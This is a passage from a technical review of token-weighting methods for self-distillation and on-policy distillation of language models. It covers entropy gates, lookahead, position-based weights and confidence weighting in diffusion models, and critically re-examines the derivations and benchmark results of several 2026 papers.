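$$\kappa_t = \operatorname{clip}\big(e^{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,d_t},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\big),$$

where $d_t$ is the log-probability gap between the teacher, which has seen the privileged information, and the student. If that information makes a token 10% more likely, the token gets 1.1 times the credit in a correct answer and 0.91 times the blame in a wrong one. Since $\kappa_t$ is always positive, every sampled token's update keeps the sign of the advantage.

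The experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that also reads images. Averaged over five tests of reasoning about images, it scored 51.49 before training, 52.49 after plain self-distillation, 53.86 after GRPO and 56.18 after RLSD. Adding the GRPO and distillation losses together gave 52.91. However, the RLSD run started with an equal mix of $\kappa_t$ and a weight of 1, then faded $\kappa_t$ out over the first 50 of 200 steps. The weights therefore stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, and every token had the same weight for the last three quarters of training. A gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is large for such a small change, so either the first 50 steps matter a great deal or separate runs can differ by a couple of points.

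The paper also states that the teacher affects only the size of updates and never their direction. That is true of each sampled token but not of the average update. For small gaps,

$$A\,\kappa_t \approx A + |A|\,d_t,$$

and the second term is the signal of sampled-token distillation, scaled by the size of the advantage. Return to the prefix where the student gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, the teacher gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward doesn't depend on the choice. The expected push on the likely token's logit is −0.028 if the advantage is 1 and −0.029 if it is −1. In both cases RLSD moves the student towards the teacher. Clipping and fading keep this pull weak, which may be why RLSD avoided the late decline of plain self-distillation, but they do not remove it.

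The gap also may not identify the tokens that deserve credit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it measures how extra information changes a prediction, not how changing a token would affect the outcome. In their tests with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a score of this type separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. Five training configurations that used such scores reached 24.2% to 33.9% on AIME 2025 (avg@4), compared with 64.2% for GRPO with the outcome reward alone.

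### The entropy gate

EGRSD keeps RLSD's ratio, without the fading, and adds a gate. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the privileged teacher at position $t$ and $H_{\max}$ the highest such entropy in the batch (or 1 nat, if that is larger). The gate and the full token signal are

$$\omega_t = \operatorname{clip}\Big(1 - \gamma\,\frac{H_t}{H_{\max}},\; 0.1,\; 1\Big), \qquad A\,\kappa_t\,\omega_t.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly entropy lowers a token's gate, and $\gamma = 0$ turns the gate off. Suppose $\gamma = 0.3$, the usual setting, and the most uncertain token in the batch has an entropy of 4 nats. A token inside an arithmetic step with an entropy of 0.1 nats gets a gate of 0.99, and a token with an entropy of 2 nats gets 0.85. No token's gate can fall below 0.7 at this setting. The floor of 0.1 only matters when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.9. Ke and colleagues included the floor because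 other researchers had found that entirely suppressing uncertain tokens harms reasoning.

One extreme token sets the scale for the whole batch, which can contain more than 30,000 tokens. The gate for the same token at 2 nats rises from 0.85 to 0.93 if its batch happens to include a token at 8 nats.

The form of the gate comes from the shrinkage formula, in which the best factor for a signal $m$ with noise variance $v$ is $1/(1 + v/m^2)$. Ke and colleagues assume that the noise ratio $v/m^2$ is at most $a_0 H_t/H_{\max}$ for some constant $a_0$. In the worst case the best factor is then

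$$\frac{1}{1 + a_0 H_t/H_{\max}}.$$

The gate is the straight line that meets this curve at zero entropy and at maximum entropy, so $\gamma = a_0/(1+a_0)$. If $\gamma = 0.3$, then $a_0 = 0.43$, meaning that even at the most uncertain token the noise variance is less than half the squared signal. If $\gamma = 0.9$, then $a_0 = 9$, and the line fits the curve poorly. At half the maximum entropy, the curve is at 0.18 and the line is at 0.55.

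Ke and colleagues call the assumed link between noise and entropy a heuristic and make no claim about the value of $a_0$. So the derivation explains why a gate should fall as entropy rises if noise also rises, but it cannot show that noise does rise. Like the shrinkage formula, it also does not account for averaging over the other tokens in a batch.

Their main evidence for the link comes from 5.5 million tokens in 1,688 answers to test problems. They sorted the tokens by teacher entropy into ten equal groups and computed the average log-probability gap in each. The gap averaged 0.00237 nats in the group where the teacher was most certain and 0.329 nats where it was least certain, a 139-fold difference. *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a separate 4-billion-parameter teacher scoring 2,400 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Most of the large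 gaps occurred at prefixes with high teacher entropy.

A gap can be large without being noisy. When both models are almost certain of the same token, the gap must be small, so some increase with entropy is almost automatic. A reference solution should also change the teacher's predictions most where the problem allows several approaches, which is where a student would benefit from guidance. Supporting the premise would require showing that the gaps at uncertain prefixes vary more relative to their correct value, or that following them helps less. EGRSD also already limits the effect of large gaps, since clipping prevents the ratio from changing any token's weight by more than 20%.

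A further problem is that the gate multiplies everything, including the reward. Take a token in a correct answer with $A = 1$, $\kappa_t = 1.2$ and $\omega_t = 0.7$. Its signal is 0.84, which is lower than the 1 it would get from the reward alone, even though the teacher favours the token. If the worry is that an uncertain teacher gives poor evidence, it would be more natural to shrink only the teacher's contribution:

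$$A\,\big(1 + \omega_t(\kappa_t - 1)\big).$$

This gives 1.14 in the example and falls back to the plain reward signal as the gate closes. *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* uses roughly this method. Higher teacher entropy weakens the teacher's adjustment, while a separate mechanism preserves the credit from the answer checker.

A loss that consists only of distillation avoids this difficulty because it has no reward to shrink. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses such a loss and weights each token by $e^{-\beta H_t}$, divided by the average so that the mean weight stays at 1. With $\beta = 1$, a token at zero entropy counts 7.4 times as much as one at 2 nats, whereas in EGRSD with $\gamma = 0.3$, no token counts more than 1.43 times as much as another. *I-SDPO* warns that its weights cannot correct a teacher that is confidently wrong.

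### Locks, forks and pivots

Ke and colleagues distinguish three situations by the teacher's entropy. At a lock, the entropy is low, as in the middle of a calculation. At a fork, it is high and stays high over the following tokens. At a pivot, it is briefly high and then drops, often at a word such as "alternatively" that marks a change of approach. The basic gate reduces the signal at pivots as much as at forks, and they want to keep it at pivots.

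Their lookahead variant, CL-EGRSD, therefore replaces $H_t$ in the gate by the lowest entropy in a short window:

$$\min(H_t, H_{t+1}, \dots, H_{t+W}).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $W = 5$ and the batch maximum is 4 nats. A token at 2 nats gets a gate of 0.5 without lookahead. If the entropy drops to 0.05 nats within the next five tokens, the gate rises to 0.99. If the lowest entropy in that window is 1.7 nats, the gate rises only to 0.58. Ke and colleagues prove that taking the minimum restores more weight at pivots than any other rule whose output never exceeds the current entropy, never falls when one of the entropies rises, and equals the shared value when all the entropies are the same.

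Of the 5.5 million tokens, 20.9% were pivots. With $\gamma = 0.3$, lookahead raised the gate by an average of 0.111 at pivots and 0.053 at forks.

This distinction probably doesn't capture anything about reasoning. A proof may depend on whether the next word is "induction" or "cases", but the word after it can be nearly certain either way. The lookahead rule would classify this choice as a pivot simply because the text becomes predictable again. Most text contains a predictable token every few words, and in two answers that Ke and colleagues annotated, 13 of the 14 highest entropy peaks had a near-certain token within the window. At such peaks, lookahead mostly switches the gate off.

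Apart from the batch maximum, the basic gate depends only on the prefix and the hidden solution. The lookahead gate also depends on the token the student sampled at position $t$, because that token affects the later entropies. It can therefore push the student towards tokens that lead into predictable text, even when the reward does not favour them.

### Results with and without the gate

Ke and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps, updating only small added matrices. Each step used 32 problems with one rollout per problem, cut off at 1,024 tokens. Test answers averaged more than 11,000 tokens. If training rollouts would have been similarly long without the cutoff, most stopped before reaching an answer and earned a reward of zero, so the outcome reward may have done little to guide training.

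The averages below cover AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, MATH-500, the college-level Minerva Math and the grade-school GSM8K (avg@4).

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.59 | 67.28 |
| GRPO | 65.90 | 67.41 |
| Uniform self-distillation | 66.61 | 67.51 |
| EGRSD | 67.24 | 68.23 |
| EGRSD with lookahead | 67.14 | 69.32 |

Without lookahead, the average gain over uniform self-distillation is 0.63 points on the smaller model and 0.72 on the larger. About nine tenths of the smaller model's gain comes from AIME 2024, where it scores 3.4 points higher, or one problem out of 30. On the larger model, adding lookahead raises the HMMT 2025 score by 7.1 points, about two problems, but slightly lowers the total score on the other five tests.

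EGRSD's answers on the 4-billion-parameter model were also shorter than those of uniform self-distillation (11,064 tokens against 11,787). This difference is weak evidence of the gate's effect, because EGRSD's reward includes a bonus of up to 50% for short correct answers, while uniform self-distillation uses no reward.

EGRSD differs from uniform self-distillation in its loss, reward and gate, so a comparison with $\gamma = 0$, which removes only the gate, better isolates the gate's effect. Ke and colleagues also use this setting as a stand-in for RLSD, which had no public code. They evaluated four snapshots of each run on the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows five of their nine settings and adds the mean over snapshots.

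| $\gamma$ | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.16 | 67.97 | 67.64 | 66.81 | 67.40 |
| 0.1 | 66.82 | 66.92 | 67.67 | 68.32 | 67.43 |
| 0.3 | 66.99 | 67.47 | 66.53 | 68.23 | 67.31 |
| 0.6 | 66.87 | 67.33 | 67.70 | 68.06 | 67.49 |
| 0.9 | 66.58 | 66.76 | 67.43 | 67.83 | 67.15 |

On average, the run without a gate scored slightly higher than the run with $\gamma = 0.3$, whose last snapshot gave the 68.23 in the main results. All nine means lie between 67.15 and 67.49. Every gated run scored higher than the ungated run at the last snapshot but lower at the second. Perhaps the gate slows learning and then protects against a later decline, but one ungated run is not enough to establish that.

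The mean over all 36 snapshots is 67.32, only 0.04 above the score before training, so there was hardly any improvement for the gate to add to. The snapshots have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If $\gamma$ made no difference and scores varied randomly by that much, the best of nine settings would on average score 0.7 points above the mean, which is about EGRSD's lead over uniform self-distillation.

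The lookahead results have a similar problem. In the paper's comparison of window lengths, EGRSD scores 68.23 without lookahead and 69.32 with a five-token window, but the first run used $\gamma = 0.3$ and the second used $\gamma = 1$. An appendix reports runs with matching values of $\gamma$ on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and Minerva Math.

| $\gamma$ | Window | HMMT 2025 | Mean of the four tests |
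|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 45.42 | 56.89 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 45.00 | 56.00 |
| 0.5 | none | 43.33 | 55.10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 47.50 | 55.75 |
| 1 | none | 47.50 | 56.28 |
| 1 | 3 | 37.50 | 53.02 |
| 1 | 5 | 52.50 | 58.64 |
| 1 | 7 | 43.33 | 56.00 |

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the five-token window lowers the score on all four tests. With $\gamma = 1$, it raises all four scores, but windows of three and seven tokens lower the mean. It is hard to see why looking ahead five tokens would help so much when three or seven do harm. The HMMT scores for these windows range from 37.5 to 52.5, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the window.

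Ke and colleagues chose $\gamma = 1$ and the five-token window from this sweep because the combination had the highest average on the six tests in the main comparison. They also took the smaller model's settings from their sweeps. They therefore used the test scores both to choose the method's settings and to measure its success. Choosing $\gamma$ and $W$ on a separate set of problems would have avoided this.

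Two further experiments used other starting models. On AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which already had extensive reasoning training, the lookahead variant with $\gamma = 0.5$ scored 61.45, against 60.63 before training and 60.13 for uniform self-distillation. On Olmo-3-7B Base, which had no reasoning training, it scored 26.72, against 25.49 before training and 25.25 for uniform self-distillation. Ke and colleagues attribute these gains to the gate, but neither experiment includes a run with $\gamma = 0$, so the reward alone could explain them. GRPO, which also uses the reward, scored 25.95 on Olmo.

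### A second loss where the teacher is uncertain

An uncertain teacher can also be a reason to ask for a better signal. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, keep the sampled-token loss at every position and add a forward KL term wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats:

$$\ell_t = \ell_t^{\mathrm{reverse}} + \mathbf 1[H_t > 0.8]\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

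They compute the extra term over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. This term pulls the student towards every continuation to which the teacher assigns a high probability. It adds a loss at positions where the teacher is uncertain, whereas EGRSD would reduce the existing loss there.

Jin and colleagues were concerned that distillation reduces diversity. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with the standard loss, then had both models answer AIME problems. The student was much more confident than the teacher, with entropy of at least 1 nat at only 6.8% of its tokens, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

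They also simulated a student learning from a fixed distribution over 80 tokens. The student's most likely token changed 7.3 times during training on average with a low-entropy teacher, and 84 times with a high-entropy teacher. They take this as a sign that reverse KL gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain. But the high-entropy teacher's two most likely tokens differ in probability by a factor of only 1.2, compared with almost 2 for the low-entropy teacher. Small errors can therefore swap their order in the student, so frequent changes in its most likely token don't imply that the student is far from the teacher.

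The results on language models are more persuasive. The table gives average gains over standard on-policy distillation on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Student | Gain in avg@8 | Gain in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.80 | 5.05 |

The gains are larger for pass@8, as expected if the students kept more ways of approaching a problem. On AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's lead grew as attempts rose from 8 to 128. Part of the gain of 5.05 again depends on a few problems, since it reflects a 10-point gain on AIME 2024, which amounts to three problems.

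Jin and colleagues tested whether the extra loss must be applied where the teacher is uncertain. On four of the problem sets, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 30.4 with standard distillation and 31.7 with their method (avg@8). Adding forward KL at every position gave 30.2, and adding it at a random 20% of positions gave 29.4. A bonus for high student entropy kept entropy at a similar level to their method but also scored 30.2, so the benefit does not seem to come from randomness alone. These differences are small, and single runs can vary. When the researchers raised the entropy threshold from 0.8 to 1.2, the MATH-500 score fell from 68.7 to 64.8, but at 1.6 it was 68.1.

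This method and EGRSD respond in opposite ways to the same observation, but their teachers differ. Jin and colleagues use a larger model, which can assign probability to alternatives that the student has not learned. EGRSD's teacher is the student's own starting model with a solution added, so much of its uncertainty is the student's own. A fuller loss can also remove the noise from sampling a single token without discarding the training signal at that position, as discussed in the section on variance.

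*EGAD* (2026) changes the target's sharpness instead. It divides the teacher's and student's logits by a temperature that is low where the teacher is confident and high where it is uncertain. A higher temperature flattens both distributions, so differences among the less likely tokens count for more in the comparison.

### The teacher's top probability in diffusion models

A diffusion language model doesn't write from left to right. It starts from a text in which every token is masked and fills in the positions over many steps. During its own attempts, a student can reach half-finished texts unlike anything the teacher saw in training. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, reduce the weight of positions where this leaves the teacher unsure. Their weight is the teacher's highest probability for any token at the position, raised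 to a power $\gamma$:

$$w = \big(\max_v \pi_T(v)\big)^{\gamma}.$$

They found that $\gamma = 1$ worked best. A position where the teacher's top token has probability 0.9 then gets a weight of 0.9, and one where the top token has probability 0.05 gets a weight of 0.05. The rule sets no minimum weight, so it reduces the weight of uncertain positions far more than EGRSD's gate does.

Sun and colleagues prove that the weights reduce variance. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the gradient's variance that comes from positions with a top probability below $\tau$, and assume that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. Weighting then multiplies the total variance by at most $1 - \alpha(1 - \tau^{2\gamma})$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, this reduces the variance by at least 60%. As with the shrinkage formula, the weights also reduce the signal at those positions, and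 the result does not account for that loss. A second theorem bounds how far the student's output can fall short of the teacher's. It assumes that the disagreement the weights discount is small, so it is not evidence that discounting that disagreement is safe.

The experiments distilled two teachers, the 110-million-parameter MDLM and the 7-billion-parameter Dream, into much smaller students. The scores are perplexities, which measure how improbable the student's text is under a stronger language model (lower is better).

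| Training | MDLM student | Dream student |
|---|---|---|
| On teacher-written text only | 32.48 | 25.23 |
| Then on the student's own attempts | 25.38 | 24.96 |
| With confidence weights | 27.44 | 20.88 |
| With weights and a penalty for rapid change | 24.75 | 19.83 |

The weights alone made the MDLM student worse and the Dream student much better. Sun and colleagues' theory offers a possible reason. It requires a teacher whose confidence matches its reliability, and the larger Dream model is more likely to meet that condition. The MDLM student improved on its unweighted score only after they added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. They did not test that penalty without the weights, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed to the final result.

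Perplexity also favours this kind of weighting. Teachers tend to be confident about predictable tokens, and a student that concentrates on those will write text to which another model assigns high probability. The best MDLM student had a lower perplexity than its teacher, 24.75 against 27.04, which shows that low perplexity is not the same as faithful imitation. For the Dream student, Sun and colleagues also computed MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles a reference set. It rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when the student began to train on its own attempts, but adding the confidence weights lowered it to 0.68. They interpret the drop as a loss of diversity, the same problem that led Jin and colleagues to strengthen the signal where the teacher is uncertain.

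## Why confidence is not reliability

A teacher may be uncertain because several continuations are good, and it may be confident in a bad one. The entropy gate mishandles both cases because it treats uncertainty as the sign of a poor guide. A trainer needs to know whether following the teacher at a given prefix would help the student reach a correct answer. Liu and colleagues call this property reliability and derive a token weight from it.

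They give each position a hidden indicator $I_t$, which is 1 if matching the teacher there helps the student keep or recover a correct solution, and 0 otherwise. A trainer who could see $I_t$ would drop the positions where it is 0 and minimise $\mathbb E[I_t D_t]$, where $D_t$ is the forward KL between teacher and student. In practice the trainer sees only the context $c_t$, which consists of the problem, the solution shown to the teacher and the tokens so far. This context determines $D_t$, so averaging over the hidden indicator gives

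$$\mathbb E[I_t D_t] = \mathbb E\big[\Pr(I_t = 1 \mid c_t)\, D_t\big].$$

The ideal weight is therefore the probability that the teacher's signal helps. The derivation assumes that an unhelpful signal neither helps nor harms. If unhelpful signals did as much harm as helpful ones did good, any prefix where the signal has less than a one-half probability of helping should get a weight of zero, but the formula would still give a weight of 0.4 when that probability is 0.4.

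Teacher entropy can rank prefixes in the wrong order. Suppose at one prefix the teacher gives "induction" and "cases" a probability of 0.5 each, and the student can finish the proof either way. At another, the student is stuck in a repetition loop like the one Fu and colleagues described, and the teacher gives 0.98 to one more repetition. The teacher's entropy is 0.69 nats at the first prefix and 0.10 at the second. The weight $e^{-H_t}$ from *I-SDPO* would be 0.50 at the first and 0.91 at the second, so the harmful signal would count almost twice as much as the harmless one. *MiniLLM* (2023), an early on-policy distillation method, also had a problem with repetition loops, especially with small students.

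### Forcing the teacher's alternatives

Liu and colleagues tested whether entropy can distinguish harmful uncertainty from the harmless kind. They used Qwen3-4B as both student and teacher, with the correct final answer in the teacher's prompt. The test has four steps:

1. The student answers 84 problems from MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Only its 62 correct answers go on to the next step.
2. The researchers run the teacher over each correct answer and pick up to five positions where its entropy is high. The second most likely token must have a probability of at least 0.02 and at least a tenth of the top token's.
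3. At each position they cut the answer, append one of the teacher's three most likely tokens, and let the student finish six times from there. They repeat this for the other two tokens.
4. A position is viable if at least two of the three tokens lead to the correct answer in five or more of the six attempts. It is failing if no token does so in more than two. The researchers exclude everything in between.

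The student has to finish the answers because a teacher that knows the result could recover from almost any token.

The test found 271 viable and 8 failing positions across 61 problems. To compare predictors, Liu and colleagues subtracted each problem's average score from the scores of its positions. They then computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing position scores higher than a randomly chosen viable one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

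| Predictor of failure | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy | 0.51 | 0.50–0.84 |
| Change in the prediction under random perturbation of the network | 0.51 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Dirichlet precision, another measure of that change | 0.54 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Teacher's entropy over its 16 most likely tokens | 0.57 | 0.51–0.72 |
| How early the position is in the answer | 0.83 | 0.66–0.95 |

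With only eight failing positions, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.125. The interval for position still excludes chance, which is fair evidence that failures tended to come early in these answers. The evidence that position predicts failures better than entropy is much weaker, because the interval for entropy extends to 0.84. The researchers had also already selected positions with high entropy, so entropy was unlikely to predict failures well among them. This selection excluded positions where the teacher assigns high probability to a bad token.

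The small number of failures may be the more useful result. Of the labelled uncertain positions, 97% were viable, so the teacher's uncertainty on correct answers was nearly always harmless. This weakens the case for giving uncertain tokens less weight, and also the case for giving early tokens much less weight. Even if all eight failures fell in the first third of the answers and the labelled positions were evenly spread, 91% of the labelled positions in that third would be viable.

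### A weight that rises with position

Liu and colleagues nevertheless built a weight from position. For token $t$ of a rollout with $T$ tokens, it is

$$w_t = 0.25 + 0.75\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_t - 0.3}{0.1}\right), \qquad r_t = \frac{t - 0.5}{T},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The weight is 0.29 at the start, 0.63 at 30% of the way through, 0.91 at the halfway point and almost 1 at the end. The method otherwise follows the self-distillation of Zhao and colleagues, except that it averages within each rollout before averaging across rollouts.

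The table gives avg@12 for Qwen3-4B. The last column gives results from a rerun of Jin and colleagues' entropy-aware method, which adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain.

| Test | Uniform weights | Position weights | Entropy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.33 | 95.34 | 95.33 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.19 | 76.20 | 73.61 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 67.78 | 65.65 |
| HMMT 2025 | 43.89 | 43.33 | 41.94 |

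Weighting tokens by position raised scores by 1.0 and 1.1 points on the two AIME sets, about a third of a problem each. Averaged over the four tests, the gain was 0.39 points on this model, 0.35 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.50 on Olmo-3-7B-Think. Three other schedules also beat uniform weights on average, by 0.30 to 0.65 points, and the researchers fixed all the schedules before seeing any scores. However, the three random seeds only resample test answers from a single trained model, so the reported spread doesn't include variation between training runs.

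Another comparison on AIME 2024 suggests that those differences matter. Position weights with the baseline's averaging over all tokens scored 74.54, below the uniform baseline. Uniform weights with averaging within rollouts scored 74.72. Only the run with both changes beat the baseline, scoring 76.20. Liu and colleagues conclude that the changes complement each other. But they cut training rollouts off at 1,024 tokens, and rollouts that reach the limit all have the same length, so the two kinds of averaging give almost the same result for them. If most rollouts reached the limit, the 1.7-point difference between the two runs with position weights is probably noise.

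The cutoff also changes a token's relative position, and therefore its weight. Token 900 of a rollout cut at 1,024 tokens gets a weight of almost 1. If the complete answer would have run to 12,000 tokens, the same token would fall in its first tenth, where the formula gives 0.32. The viability test measured positions in complete answers. Training ran with the model's extended thinking off, and this shortens answers, so some rollouts may have finished within the limit.

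The entropy-aware rerun scored 1.0 to 2.0 points below the uniform baseline on the three harder tests, but this is weak evidence against using entropy to weight tokens. The rerun mainly uses a reverse KL loss, while the baseline uses forward KL, which Zhao and colleagues had found to work much better in self-distillation. Jin and colleagues had also designed the entropy-aware method for a larger teacher with its own knowledge.

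### Teachers far into a student's answer

Experiments with separate teachers suggest the opposite schedule. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a teacher that was the same model after further reinforcement learning. They tested rollout limits from 500 to 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best, while runs at 10,000 and 15,000 deteriorated late in training. At 15,000, the student's entropy surged first at the ends of answers and then at earlier positions.

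They also took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher continue from there. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 0.02 higher.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar decline with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30% of each answer's tokens worked at least as well as training on all of them, and training on the last 30% achieved little. The paper therefore weights each token by the share of the answer's total disagreement that is still to come:

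$$w_t = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} |d_k|}{\sum_{k<T} |d_k|}.$$

This weight falls from 1 to 0 over the course of the answer. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the weighting raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 48.0 to 49.7 and the average over five mathematics and coding tests from 55.3 to 57.1.

The paper's theory does not explain the decline. It derives a weight based on the ratio of the teacher's probability for the prefix to the student's. When the student generates the prefixes, this ratio averages exactly 1 at every length, because a few prefixes with very large ratios balance the many with very small ones. Using the ratio directly damaged training, and the steady decline appears only in the formula that replaced it.

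### Guidance on right and wrong answers

A more direct test asks whether the teacher's update favours the tokens that lead to success. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, estimated the probability $P_v$ that the student reaches a correct answer after each possible next token $v$. The best push on that token's logit is then

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid c)\,(P_v - \bar P),$$

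where $\bar P$ is the student's average success rate at the prefix. If two equally likely tokens lead to success 90% and 30% of the time, the pushes are $+0.15$ and $-0.15$. If both succeed 90% of the time, there is nothing to learn and the pushes are zero.

Armandpour and colleagues compared this ideal with the distillation gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They sampled 45,000 to 200,000 completions per question. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, answering questions about reading passages (BoolQ) and general knowledge (MMLU). Three of the eight teachers were larger models, and the other five were the student itself with worked solutions in its prompt.

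On BoolQ, the average similarity was about 0.03, with a standard deviation above 0.8. At a prefix with two tokens to compare, the similarity can only be 1 or −1. Depending on the teacher, 50% to 53% of the signals pointed towards success. Guidance was better on wrong answers, with averages of 0.028 to 0.058 across the four combinations of model and test, than on right ones, with averages of 0.001 to 0.012. One of the four differences, for the larger student on MMLU, could be due to chance.

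Neither position nor disagreement predicted which signals would help. The correlation of similarity with position ranged from −0.01 to 0.04 and was about −0.03 on hard AIME questions. Its correlation with disagreement, measured by KL, never exceeded 0.03 for any teacher. Keeping only the signals that pointed towards success, which requires knowing the success rates, would have made the average signal at least ten times stronger. That is an upper bound on how much a reliability weight could strengthen the signal. The gain in accuracy may be much smaller, since other experiments found that removing noisy supervision changes little.

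| | Student answers used | Does the teacher see a solution? | Quantity measured | Change along the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | correct | final answer only | how often the teacher's alternatives ruin the answer | falls |
| Li and colleagues | longer than 16,000 tokens | no | accuracy gained if the teacher takes over | falls |
| Armandpour and colleagues | right and wrong | in five of eight cases | whether the update favours tokens that lead to success | almost none |

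These results are compatible because they measure different things. Near the end of a correct answer, the student will probably finish correctly whichever token comes next. If its chance of success is 0.98 after one token and 0.99 after another, the position is viable, but the teacher can improve that chance by at most 0.01. Earlier, the chances might be 0.3 and 0.7, so a good signal helps a lot and a bad one does a lot of harm. Liu and colleagues measured the risk of harm, and Li and colleagues measured the possible benefit. Both shrink as the outcome depends less on the remaining tokens.

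This also helps explain why guidance looks worse on correct answers, where the student has less to gain. Part of the difference may be measurement error, since similar success rates are hard to rank from a limited number of completions. But the difference remains when prefixes are weighted in proportion to how much the choice matters. With this weighting, the averages for the smaller student on BoolQ are 0.046 on correct answers and 0.110 on incorrect ones.

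The choice of answers also matters because correct answers contain few prefixes with faulty reasoning. By the time a student has written 16,000 tokens, its reasoning has often gone wrong, and a teacher that continues the answer starts from that faulty reasoning.

The two weighting rules conflict, since one gives the last token 3.5 times the weight of the first and the other gives it almost none. But they apply over different ranges. The rollouts of Liu and colleagues stopped at 1,024 tokens, and at about that length the teacher in the other experiment still led by 0.37. A weight that rises over the first thousand tokens could be compatible with one that falls over the next fifteen thousand, though nobody has tested the combination.

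### Confidence that comes from seeing the solution

A privileged teacher can be confident simply because it has seen the solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how this changes a model's reasoning. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 fairly hard problems and counted how often it used ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

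| The model sees the problem and | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| an answer it wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| the full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The full solution also lowered the model's average entropy from 0.385 to 0.218 nats.

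The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written while seeing the full solution. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 20.2. After the same training on 800 correct answers it had written without seeing the solution, it scored 51.0. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuning on answers without expressions of uncertainty lowered AIME 2024 scores for all four models tested. The strongest model's score dropped from 50.0 to 30.0, or from 15 problems solved to 9.

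On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the DeepSeek model lost about 40% of its AIME 2024 score, whereas GRPO raised the score from 54.7 to 56.0. The teacher's and student's predictions differed unusually strongly at the uncertainty words, with a KL averaging 0.516 nats where the student wrote a form of "Hmm", compared with 0.076 overall. To test whether losing these words causes the damage, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with an advantage of −0.5 or lower for every such word, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation.

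The harm depends on how varied the problems are. On a chemistry dataset with six types of question, self-distillation beat GRPO and produced shorter answers. In mathematics, it quickly reached high training scores with up to 128 training problems but fell behind GRPO with 512. Its score on unseen problems stayed below the starting model's, even after training on the full set of about 14,000. Zhao and colleagues reported gains on unseen mathematics problems, but they limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens, while Kim and colleagues allowed 20,480.

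An entropy gate offers little protection here, because it leaves the signal at nearly full strength wherever the solution has made the teacher confident. The viability test would probably miss the problem too, because replacing one "wait" in a correct answer seldom ruins it. The damage appears later, when the student makes a mistake on a new problem and no longer stops to check.

### Judging whole answers

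Some methods measure reliability over a whole answer or question, where a trainer can compare the teacher's signal with the outcome. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) adds up the teacher's signal along each rollout and discards rollouts where the total contradicts the answer checker, which are wrong answers that the teacher favours and right answers that it disfavours. Such contradictions are common. When Li and colleagues ranked rollouts by their average log-probability gap, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.73 with one teacher and 0.75 with another, which means that the wrong answer scored higher in about a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

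*GATES* (2026) does not need a checker. Its teacher sees a source document, while its student sees only the question. The method samples several answers from the teacher and trains on the question only if their final results agree. Unlike entropy, agreement does not penalize a teacher for reaching the same result by different routes. Sampling the extra answers takes more compute, but they also serve as training text, and most of the method's gain comes from learning from them. Scoring the student's own rollouts added only a little.

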